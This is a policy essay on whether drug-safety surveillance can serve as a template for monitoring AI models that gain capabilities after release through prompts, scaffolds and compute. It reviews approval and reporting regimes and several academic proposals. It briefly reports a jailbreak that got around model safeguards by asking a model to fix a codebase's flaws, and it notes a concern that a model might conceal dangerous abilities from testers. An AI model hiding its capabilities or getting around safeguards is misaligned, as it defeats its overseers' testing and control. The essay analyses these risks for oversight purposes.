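# Drug-safety surveillance as a model for AI: fixed molecules and capabilities that grow in use

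## How drugs are watched after approval, and why AI models are compared with them

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms, mostly after they have gone on sale. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose definition is the usual one, describes it in *Regulation and Prequalification* as the science and activities of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing "adverse effects or any other medicine/vaccine related problem". Governments pay for this work because the tests a medicine passes before approval miss some of its effects, which become apparent only as large numbers of people take it.

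AI companies also release products whose effects nobody fully knows, and proposals for monitoring AI models in use often follow the example of drug safety. But a drug's molecule stays the same for as long as it is sold, while an AI model can often do more a year after its release than it could at first, because people have learned to prompt it better, connected it to other software or trained it further. Some of those people want to cause harm. A system built to find the hidden effects of a fixed product may therefore not work for one whose abilities grow in use.

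### Why trials miss harms

A company that wants to sell a new medicine first tests it on people in clinical trials. WHO says these trials are limited because they are short and include relatively few people, whom the researchers select. According to MDedge, a medical news service, most of the pivotal trials, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on for approvals, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

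A trial of that size can easily miss a rare harm. If a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a case. Once 30,000 people have taken the drug, the chance is 95%. Even if a case did occur in the trial, it would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, because people fall ill during trials for many reasons and a single case is easily attributed to chance.

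Recruiting more patients would not reveal every harm. A harm that takes three years to develop cannot appear in a six-month trial of any size, and a harm that depends on another illness cannot appear if the researchers excluded people with that illness. In the formula, *p* is then close to zero for the people in the trial and much higher for some of those who will later take the drug. On the simplest account, the drug could already cause all these harms when the regulator approved it, and it has not changed by the time a doctor sees one.

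### One report, from the clinic to the label

The FDA (2024) has published a full account of a single report about Veozah (fezolinetant) and what followed. The agency had approved the drug in May 2023 to treat menopausal hot flashes. Its label already warned of raised liver values and called for blood tests. In May 2024, US retail pharmacies dispensed it to an estimated 28,700 patients.

Within 40 days of starting Veozah, one patient whose liver tests had been normal developed fatigue, dark urine, jaundice, and itching that spread from the hands and feet to the whole body. The blood level of one liver enzyme rose to more than ten times normal. The prescriber checked for other causes with ultrasound and tests for viral hepatitis and found none. After the patient stopped taking the drug, the symptoms faded and the blood values slowly fell.

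The case was reported to FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which was then the agency's database for reports about drugs. An adverse event report records that a harm followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it, and a single report is often not enough to establish the cause. But this patient had normal tests at the start, fell ill soon after the first doses with no other apparent cause, and recovered after stopping the drug, so the reviewers concluded that Veozah had caused the injury. On 12 September 2024, sixteen months after approving the drug, the FDA announced a new warning on the label and added blood tests in the first two months to those already due at months three, six and nine. On 16 December it added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

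Many harms are visible only as a pattern across reports, so regulators pool the reports. The FDA used to process about 6 million a year in seven separate databases, which covered vaccines, medical devices, foods and cosmetics as well as drugs. It is replacing them with a single platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026) dates the launch to 11 March 2026. The widest pool is VigiBase, the global database of WHO's drug-monitoring programme. *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, gives its size as more than 40 million reports from over 160 countries at the end of 2024. The reports use standard vocabularies for drugs and reactions, so two doctors who describe the same thing in different words can add to the same count. The count is useful only if the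 product's name refers to the same thing in every report, which is doubtful when the product is an AI model.

The process that leads from database to decision is easiest to follow in Europe, because the European Medicines Agency describes it in its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies must report serious cases to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, within 15 days. Software then produces summaries for each active substance every one, three or six months, depending on the substance, and staff screen them for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm strongly enough to justify investigation. Deciding whether a drug and a reaction appear together more often than chance would explain is a separate statistical problem.

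| Stage in the EU system, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that the agency's staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals that the agency's safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Assessed signals that led to new product information | 26 |
| Assessed signals that led to a referral | 1 |

The later stages are not exact subsets of the earlier ones. The 1,201 potential signals concern medicines with a single EU-wide licence, and 27 of the 60 that reached the committee came from national authorities, which do their own screening. Still, the numbers drop steeply at every stage, mostly through human review. The agency's staff closed 894 of the 1,201 without validating them. They also had to compare more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates, because the same patient can appear in the database twice.

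The outcomes of these assessments varied widely in seriousness. The committee recommended telling patients that afatinib, a lung cancer drug, can make their eyelashes grow. For clozapine, an antipsychotic with a known risk to white blood cells, a new aspect of that risk led to a label change and a direct letter to health professionals. Only one assessment led to a referral, a formal EU review that can end in restrictions or loss of the licence. It followed reports of older people who needed hospital care after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Twenty-one of the 60 assessments were still open at the end of the year.

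### How often surveillance finds something, and how soon

Nicholas Downing and colleagues tried to measure this for the United States in a study in the medical journal JAMA, reported in Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017). They took the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made with living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them to the end of February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication as a safety event. About 32% of the products had at least one event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of cases fell between 2.5 and 6 years.

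Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. Another 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications, so the drug usually stayed on sale with better instructions. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, and nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs. However, products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others, so the data do not clearly show that faster approval leads to more safety problems. Downing and colleagues urged caution in interpreting these associations.

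The 4.2 years run from approval to a regulator's action. They include the time it took for enough people to use the drug, for the harm to develop, for a doctor to suspect the drug and report it, and for the agency to decide, but the figure does not separate these stages. Neither figure includes harms that nobody connected with a drug, so the 32% reflects only what the system caught.

Newer work gives a somewhat lower share. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found safety actions for 130 (23.2%) of 560 products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2019. They wanted to know whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's surveillance powers had made a difference. Across all the drugs, they found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action. Among drugs that drew an action within five years of approval, the median wait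 fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. This is decent evidence of some improvement, but it doesn't reliably show how much, because the shorter wait holds only within a group selected for its early actions.

The share also depends on which safety actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69.2%) had a later safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Most of those actions were new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, a type of change that Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning.

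### What stays the same in an AI model, and what changes

The AI models in this debate are mostly large language models. Each is a very long list of numbers, called weights (θ), which training fixes. The model takes in some text (*x*) and uses θ to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A copy with the same weights is the same model wherever it runs, so if anything in AI corresponds to a drug's molecule, it is the weights.

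Most of what people do to get better results from a model does not change θ. Suppose someone wants a model to repair a fault in a large program. The simplest way is to write a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. A prompt that includes the error message and asks the model to trace the fault step by step will often work better than a bare request, and it changes only *x*. A tool also works through *x*. The model writes a command, such as one to run the program, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. A scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that organises this. It gives the model its tools, keeps notes between steps, and repeats the process until the program passes its tests.

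Inference compute is the computing a model uses when it runs, often counted in tokens. A user can increase it, without changing the model's weights, by letting the model work longer or try many times. The formula from the clinical trials applies here too. If a model repairs the fault in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A user who can reliably recognise a successful attempt then has something close to a working repair tool, even though nearly all the attempts fail. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain is usually smaller.

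Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, such as a few hundred faults of the same type with their repairs, and it produces what is strictly speaking a different model. Who can do it depends on how the developer released the model. When a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer decides whether customers may fine-tune it and can keep records of what they do. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model without the developer seeing any of it.

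Elicitation is any means of getting a model to show what it can do, from a better prompt to fine-tuning. Testers measure effective capability, which is what the model can do under one stated form of elicitation. If someone else later gets the model to do more, the difference is called the elicitation gap. Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a particular scaffold, set of tools, permissions and safeguards.

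The comparison with Veozah only partly fits AI models. The patient's jaundice revealed a harm that the tablets could cause from the start. Some discoveries about AI models are similar, as when users come across a failure that no tester provoked. In other cases, a model does something new because somebody has built a scaffold that did not exist during testing. One can say either that the ability was hidden in the weights all along or that the user and the scaffold created it, and the choice affects what a surveillance system should record and whom it should hold responsible.

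### "Just like an FDA drug"

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared AI models with drugs on 6 May 2026, when he told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on new models. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* and Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) both reported that he wanted models that might create vulnerabilities to go through a process and come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The occasion was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had limited its release to a handful of partner companies.

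The government already had a body that tests models before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Federal News Network reported that the center had done 40 evaluations and cited a think tank's estimate that it had about 30 staff. Its agreements with developers were voluntary, and the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 kept to this voluntary approach. He had called off a ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

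*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process very different from drug approval. The order directs officials to build a classified set of tests for one type of ability, advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described the window as falling before public release, which can come much later. The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A drug company must satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug, but this order does not require developers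 to prove anything before releasing a model or give officials the power to block its release.

Practice may be stricter than the text. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In October, Shibu's (2026) *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called for a formal approval process like the FDA's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses another possible template, a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

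Hassett and Hinton were both talking about approval, but the FDA also monitors drugs after it approves them. Before approval, the maker carries the burden of proof and the public waits for the drug. Surveillance afterwards depends on reports from ordinary use and on somebody having the power to act on them. A government can adopt either one without the other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful AI models. These laws include incident reporting, which is more like FAERS than a drug licence. The June order has little surveillance of this kind. It creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could help defenders repair flaws that a model has found, but the clearinghouse's task is to track faults in software, not the behaviour of AI models.

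Drug surveillance depends on the approval process more than the usual comparison with AI implies. Veozah's label already listed the known liver risk and a testing schedule, so the FDA's reviewers could see that it needed changing. They also knew exactly what the patient had taken. An equivalent label for an AI model would have to list what the model can do, and that list would depend on the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers had used.

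## Three views of what a changing product means for surveillance

All sides agree that an AI model can do more with better prompts, tools and computing time than it did in its developer's tests. They disagree about what this means for surveillance. Some think it makes drug surveillance unworkable as a model for AI, because that approach needs a product that stays the same long enough for people to count its effects. Others, several of them working on AI in hospitals, think a product that changes after release needs more monitoring. A group of researchers in Norway argues that regulators have misidentified the product. They think capabilities belong to the whole system built around a model, so whoever builds that system should have to assess it.

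### A product without fixed edges

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most careful statement of the doubt in *An FDA for AI?*. Both are at Harvard, and Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They examine approval, which they define as a regime where a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. They list the conditions an industry must meet for such a regime to work, then check whether AI meets them. Three of the conditions matter as much for a database of reports as for a licence: the regulator can identify the product, knows roughly which harms to look for, and can combine different people's experiences of the product.

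In drug regulation, the product is the molecule. This is partly because of chemistry and partly because American drug law defines categories, such as the "new molecular entity", that companies have to fit their products into. When a doctor, a company and a regulator discuss a drug, they all mean the same molecule.

Regulators also know where to look for trouble, even though the list of possible injuries is in theory endless. Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, so reviewers look there first. Decades of measurements help them judge how likely and how serious an injury is, and Veozah's reviewers had both advantages.

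FAERS and VigiBase depend most on the condition that experience can be added up. A regulator can learn from thousands of patients' experiences with a molecule or a hip implant only if both the product and the experiences are similar enough from patient to patient to be counted together. Carpenter and Ezell call such cases "commensurable".

AI fits the condition about the product badly, because people all along the distribution chain can change a system's risks by altering it. A customer might fine-tune the model, for example, or put it in a scaffold. A regulator would have to decide when such changes amount to a new product, and there is no obvious point at which they do. A newly trained model might also resemble an old one so closely in design and data that a regulator would have little reason to treat it as new.

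When it is unclear what counts as one product, it is also unclear which reports to add together. A regulator that learns something about one AI system, from a test or an incident report, has to work out which other systems it applies to. A finding about a drug applies to everyone who takes the molecule. But suppose a bookkeeping agent built on an AI model deletes a client's records. If the cause lies in the model's weights, customers of every product built on that model need a warning, but if it lies in the permissions one company gave its agent, only that company's customers do. A regulator that gets the cause wrong will either alarm thousands of firms unnecessarily or fail to warn the affected ones.

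The condition about known harms fails more because of novelty than because of modification. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI is worse, because people cannot even list all the events. They compare tests of AI models with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices. A reporting form that asks people to choose from a list of known harms would similarly miss harms that nobody had anticipated.

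They also point to the people and institutions around a drug. Doctors need a licence to prescribe, insurers pay only for listed products, and patients can sue. The report on Veozah was useful because a prescriber had ruled out other causes of the liver injury. Few people who use AI at work have comparable training or duties, and a firm that builds on a model often knows less about it than its developer.

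This is a strong case, but Carpenter and Ezell limit it themselves. They write that nobody should read their analysis as "an impossibility result", since new policies or changes in the industry could bring about the missing conditions. They treat the shifting product as a real problem but do not list it among the greatest obstacles to approval. The obstacles they list are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and, "perhaps most important", the lack of large samples and well-defined risks.

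Their argument also doesn't support giving up surveillance and relying on approval. A regulator approves a product based on tests of that product. If customers then rebuild it, the approval applies to something people no longer use, and without surveillance nobody collects the reports that would show this. Carpenter and Ezell aimed their argument at approval, and their history of American drug law is more favorable to surveillance. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale decades before it had any power to keep them off the market. It gained that power in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell think that reporting systems could similarly teach AI regulators which risks they can govern and how to measure them, though they expect this to take considerable time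 and money. They also worry about learning by experience, because the most severe harms may be hard to escape once they have happened.

A milder version of the doubt comes from health care. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 29 researchers in Hanover in February 2025. Participants repeatedly compared medical AI with drugs, and one argued that it should go through equally rigorous trials. Bürger and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that a drug typically has a stable, well-defined composition, while an AI tool may change through software updates, retraining, new kinds of patient data or the way a clinic adapts it, so "the intervention itself is not necessarily fixed".

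Bürger and colleagues think trials of AI can still be useful. Doctors can show that a drug works without knowing how it works, and the same holds for software. But it can be hard to know which version of the software a result applies to. If a trial finds that a tool helps radiologists miss fewer fractures, and the vendor retrains the tool before the trial ends, the finding may be sound but describe the previous version. Bürger and colleagues therefore keep the comparison with drugs as a "heuristic" and recommend registries and continually updated reviews in place of single evaluations.

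Most of the changes on their list come from a vendor or a hospital, which can record the date and number the new version, much as a drug company numbers its batches. Changes made by users are harder to track, because someone who writes a better prompt or builds a new scaffold at home creates no version number and may have no reason to tell anyone.

### Why change might call for more watching

Supporters of surveillance reply that a developer cannot test a system that nobody has built yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general case for government-run reporting on AI, modeled on the medical systems. Developers and users would report incidents after release, some by legal requirement and others by choice, and the government would learn more of what the industry knows. It is harder to say what these reports would cover.

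The most direct answer comes from Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, who argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that if AI abilities shift from training to use, regulators need to extend their oversight to use. Existing rules count the computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. None of the thresholds Ansari surveys imposes duties based on computing used after training. Yet users can raise a model's abilities by letting it work longer or by giving it tools and memory, and developers can compress some abilities into small models that run on consumer hardware.

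He looks for precedents in three industries and takes three lessons from drug safety. The main lesson is to monitor "the deployed system as actually used" rather than the system the regulator approved. On this reading, drug surveillance never depended on watching a molecule in isolation, because doctors report what happened to a particular person who took a particular dose for a particular time. An AI report could likewise describe a model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards.

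His second lesson is that the regulator should run the reporting system, because the firm that deploys an AI product may have reasons to hide its failures. Drug practice supports this only in part. A public agency owns EudraVigilance, but companies must send in the serious cases they learn of, so public ownership reduces a firm's control over the stored records more than its control over what gets reported. His last lesson, about design, is that because most adverse events are minor and a few are grave, a monitor should be good at finding rare signals and need not handle the average case especially well. The European figures for 2025 fit this pattern, with far fewer signals than reports.

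Ansari writes that none of his precedents, including drug surveillance, "maps onto inference governance one-to-one". He finds the closest structural match in anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. He takes from aviation the separation of reporting from blame. He thinks the drug model fits best where several countries jointly monitor what AI systems can do. He finds AI companies' current technical controls dependable only against cooperative deployers and users of low to medium skill.

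Monitoring the deployed system solves one of Carpenter and Ezell's problems, because an incident report then identifies exactly what the person was using. But it makes another problem worse. Two customers who give the same model different tools are using different systems, and Ansari's comparison with drugs doesn't include a rule for deciding when an incident involving one system is evidence about the other.

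Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) apply drug-safety surveillance to medical AI in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. The first word of the title is a term that the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed in 2021. They begin by arguing that drugs, like AI systems, are not always understood. Doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown, or turned out to differ from what everyone had thought. Surveillance still works on these drugs because it tracks what a product does to people, which doesn't require knowing how the product does it. Balendran and colleagues then describe five practices that they think medical AI can borrow.

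| Practice in drug safety | Version for AI in health care |
|---|---|
| Studies after approval, in larger and more varied groups of patients | Tests with data from other hospitals and later years, and studies of the effect on staff and patients |
| Case reports from patients, health workers and companies | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with its version, hardware, software, data processing and the events before the error |
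| Standard vocabularies for drugs and reactions | Standard terms for data, models, training and evaluation |
| Stopping a drug, or giving it again, to see whether the harm goes or returns | Reproducing the error, then removing parts of the system to see which one is responsible |
| Labels and leaflets that list harms by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a database of known failures |

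Getting companies to keep testing after approval is already hard in the drug industry. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies five years later, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell. If a rule required AI companies to keep testing, someone would need to check that they did.

AI might do better than medicine in the row about causes. The Veozah patient recovered after stopping the drug. Giving it again would have shown the cause more clearly, but could have injured the patient a second time. Investigators of an AI failure can run the same version on the same input as often as they like. They can remove one tool, change the prompt or move the model to another scaffold, and see which change stops the failure. Engineers call removing one part at a time an ablation study. If the bookkeeping agent deletes records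 only when it has a certain permission, the investigators know whom to warn. They have also answered, for that one failure, the question of cause that Carpenter and Ezell thought so hard in general.

They can do this only if they still have everything that the user had. A developer may have withdrawn the version, and the user may not have kept the scaffold or the conversation. The proposed case report therefore has to include much more than a drug's name and dose. The method suits hospitals for the same reason, because they keep records and know who operates their equipment. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" AI systems, which do not change after approval. The practices in the table are therefore most likely to work for the AI products that are most like drugs.

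General-purpose models in hospitals are less like drugs, and in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) think the evidence about these models should be grouped differently. Older medical AI did one job. A model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, learned from the records of a certain group of patients and was bound to get worse as the patients changed, so hospitals monitored each model for that decline. Large language models aren't trained for any one clinical task or group of patients, so there is no reason to assume the same steady decline. Their performance still varies with the prompt, the setting and the age of their knowledge, in ways that are not always predictable.

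Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring capabilities, meaning functions such as summarising or translating that many tasks share. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write instructions for patients going home. The model occasionally leaves something out of each kind of document, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern in any one kind. When the hospital examines all three together, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

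Grouping the tasks makes a fault they share easier to detect. Suppose each task normally averages two faulty documents a month, independently of the others, and in some month each produces four. For a single task, chance alone would produce four or more in about one month in seven, so nobody would be alarmed. For the three tasks together, the normal average is six, and chance would produce twelve or more in only about one month in fifty. But if only one task had gone wrong, adding the other two would have made the problem harder to see.

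This gives regulators an alternative to comparing whole systems. They could count reports about two very different products together if the reports concern the same function of the same model. Kellogg and colleagues hope that hospitals will pool their findings without sharing their data. They admit that nobody has a complete list of capabilities to sort reports by, that people cannot check every measure by hand, and that a vendor may change a model's weights without the hospital's knowledge. Staff may also refine their prompts to develop private uses that they never report. The researchers suggest offering recognition and resources to employees who come forward. This might well work in a hospital, but it would have no effect on someone with a criminal purpose.

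The medical proposals by Balendran and colleagues and by Kellogg and colleagues leave a larger gap in answering the objection, because they are meant to detect systems that do their job badly. The worry about growing abilities is often about a system that does a job well, such as finding a flaw in somebody else's software, for a user who should not have that help. The record of such a case shows no omission or error, so a monitor that counts failures would need another way to recognise and count these unwelcome successes.

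Slow harms are another reason for surveillance. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) are concerned with people who come to depend on an AI companion, see less of other people, or lose skills they handed over to a machine. These harms build up over months, so a test before release cannot find them, just as a short trial misses a slow drug injury. Williams and Scurrell call drug surveillance "the closest analogue" to the surveillance they want for AI. Little of it exists at present, and they cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

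Their main change to the drug model is to give each age group its own baseline. A large increase in the time people spend talking with a chatbot may be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among adolescents, and an average over all users would hide the difference. They also want to rank incidents by severity instead of by number. They judge severity partly by the user, for instance by how well the person understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and how much money or authority they can commit on its advice. Drug regulators sometimes give weight to severity over number too, and a single well-documented case was enough to change the label of Veozah. For the slow harms they recommend the opposite, that regulators add up many mild reports before anything terrible happens.

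Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that it would be hard to show that AI was the cause. An adolescent's loneliness may come from school, family or money troubles. A difference between age groups may also be a difference between generations, because people who are 70 today grew up with different technology from people who will be 70 in forty years. The idea that relying on AI prevents learners from acquiring a skill is still a hypothesis, which they extend from research on adults. In their account, the person varies most. A chatbot whose abilities never changed could still make a lonely teenager dependent on it, so these harms justify surveillance whether or not the product changes.

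### The builder of the system

The researchers in Norway approach the matter through computer security and a recent case. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

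In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) see a mismatch between the alarming finding in this episode, which was about a model with a particular prompt and task, and the restriction, which applied to the model itself. The two sides could not settle how serious the finding was because they had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do.

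They argue that "offensive capability is a property of model, scaffold, and evaluation protocol together". The scaffold matters because it can supply most of the ability. In their own experiment, a system built around a very small model found all nine flaws planted in a program, while the model by itself found at most two. The evaluation protocol matters because a score depends on what the tester counts. In another of their tests, an automated judge rated 40% of the attacks on one model as successful, but a person who read the supposedly successful answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. If they are right, nobody can say how dangerous a model is without specifying what it is connected to and how the danger is measured.

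They argue that the developer of a model therefore cannot carry the whole duty to assess it, and that the duty should go to whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. European law already contains this principle. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, and the original provider must give it documents and access for testing. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer that builds free software into a product responsible for the security of the whole product. The revised Product Liability Directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it as a manufacturer.

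Yet a person who assembles a scaffold may have no duties under the AI Act, which assigns them to providers, deployers, distributors and importers. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used for the original training. Building a scaffold takes no training, so someone could greatly increase what a model can do without counting as its provider under this test.

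The Act also counts anyone who puts an AI system into service as a provider, which could cover assemblers, but Riegler and colleagues call this coverage "contested, incidental, and not designed for the assessment duty". A scaffold that a company uses only for its own tests may never reach the market or enter service in the legal sense. Article 25 assumes that there is already a high-risk system to modify, whereas assemblers often start from an open-weight model whose classification is in doubt. The duties that do apply to firms further down the chain are mostly about passing on information. Riegler and colleagues accept that a court might still stretch the rules to cover the assembler.

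The other reason for sharing the duty is that developers cannot know what others will achieve. A model with the same weights can score differently depending on the setup, which includes the prompt, the scaffold and the computing budget. A developer tries some setups and reports the highest score, but someone else may later get a higher one with a setup the developer didn't try. As long as everyone measures in the same way, new attempts can raise the highest known score but never lower it. The developer's figure is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, though readers can easily mistake it for an upper bound.

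Under this proposal, the developer should still publish its figures as lower bounds, describe the setups it tried, and monitor use wherever it runs the model itself. It must test open-weight models before release, because it can't monitor or recall them afterwards. Independent testers would need access and funding to try what the developer had not.

Riegler and colleagues recognise that the elicitation gap is also the best argument for keeping a model away from the public. If a developer cannot say how much others will get out of a model, restricting access is a sensible precaution. They call such restrictions necessary but insufficient. The duty they propose would bind evaluators, companies that integrate AI into products, and buyers who rely on capability figures. They do not expect attackers to assess their own tools.

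That limit matters for surveillance because the people who assemble the most harmful systems are outside the scheme. The proposal also covers measuring what systems can do, so a system for reporting harms would have to be added. Each assembler could be made answerable for reports about its own system, as a drug company is for its product, but then every system would have its own small count of reports. A scaffold with 1,000 users would be no more likely to reveal a rare harm than a clinical trial of the same size. Regulators who define the product narrowly know what each report is about but have few reports to compare, while those who define it as the weights alone have many reports about things that may have little in common.

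### The facts that divide them

These positions are partly compatible. A regulator could require every report to name the assembled system, as Riegler and colleagues would want, investigate causes with the methods of Balendran and colleagues, and still share Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about the totals. How far it should trust the result is an empirical question.

Drugs contrast sharply with AI only if a fixed molecule has fairly fixed effects. If a drug's harms vary greatly with the dose, the patient and whatever else the patient takes, drug regulators have been monitoring a variable product all along, which would support Ansari's reading of their work.

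It also matters how much, and how predictably, people can add to a model's abilities without changing its weights. A developer could allow for small, steady gains by adding a margin to its published figures. Large, sudden gains would make those figures unreliable soon after release and strengthen the case for assessing each system where somebody builds it.

Whether adding up reports is useful depends on how often a failure in one setup recurs in others. Kellogg and colleagues' view holds only if failures recur often, at least among tasks that draw on the same function. If most failures are specific to one combination of model and scaffold, then Carpenter and Ezell are right that the cases are not commensurable, and better forms and vocabularies will not change that.

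Drug surveillance relies on reports from patients and doctors who want the harm to stop. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer network intends the harm and will not report it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Supporters of surveillance therefore have to show that developers or regulators can detect such use without these reports, even when the user tries to hide it or runs the model on their own machine.

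Drug regulators often take years to act, but the drug is usually still on sale by then, so a new label can protect future patients. A warning about an AI model has to come while people are using the model and someone can still restrict it. For an open-weight model, that may mean before its release.

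## The case for finding a model's limits before release

Surveillance detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it. Some AI researchers and developers worry that this would be too late for some harms. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the first case might kill thousands of people. They want developers to find the most they can get a model to do before releasing it, add a margin for what other people will get it to do later, and use the combined estimate to decide whether to release it.

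In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, explain why learning from experience might fail for AI. Aviation and other dangerous industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. AI developers may not get that chance, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because abilities may grow before adequate safeguards exist. The paper adds that a model might conceal a dangerous ability. That would make surveillance harder, but it could also defeat a test before release.

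### Why regulators want to act before the sale

A regulator has the most influence over a company that still needs its permission to sell, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute, which studies AI policy, found that the FDA can still ask for a recall once a drug is on the market, but its ability to act and its record of acting successfully both drop significantly. Fines do not make up for the lost influence, since large technology firms can plan for them in their yearly budgets.

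Requiring approval also produces knowledge. Drug companies investigated how their products worked because they could not sell them without evidence. The AI Now Institute thinks regulators have much of their knowledge about drugs because an agency demanded it. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell, who doubted that anyone knows enough about AI's risks to run an approval system.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it thinks review before sale best suits finished applications. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays does so safely and effectively. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to list every possible harm in advance, which the institute calls a potentially intractable problem.

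Worst-case testing narrows the problem to a few severe harms that developers can name, usually involving weapons or cyberattacks, so harms nobody has named go untested. When Stelling and colleagues graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies, no company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk.

### How drug companies study misuse

Drug regulators already require something similar for one kind of harm. Under US regulations, a company seeking approval to sell a drug with potential for abuse must analyse that potential in its application and propose how tightly the law should control the drug. The FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) explains how to do this. The agency defines abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desired psychological or physiological effect.

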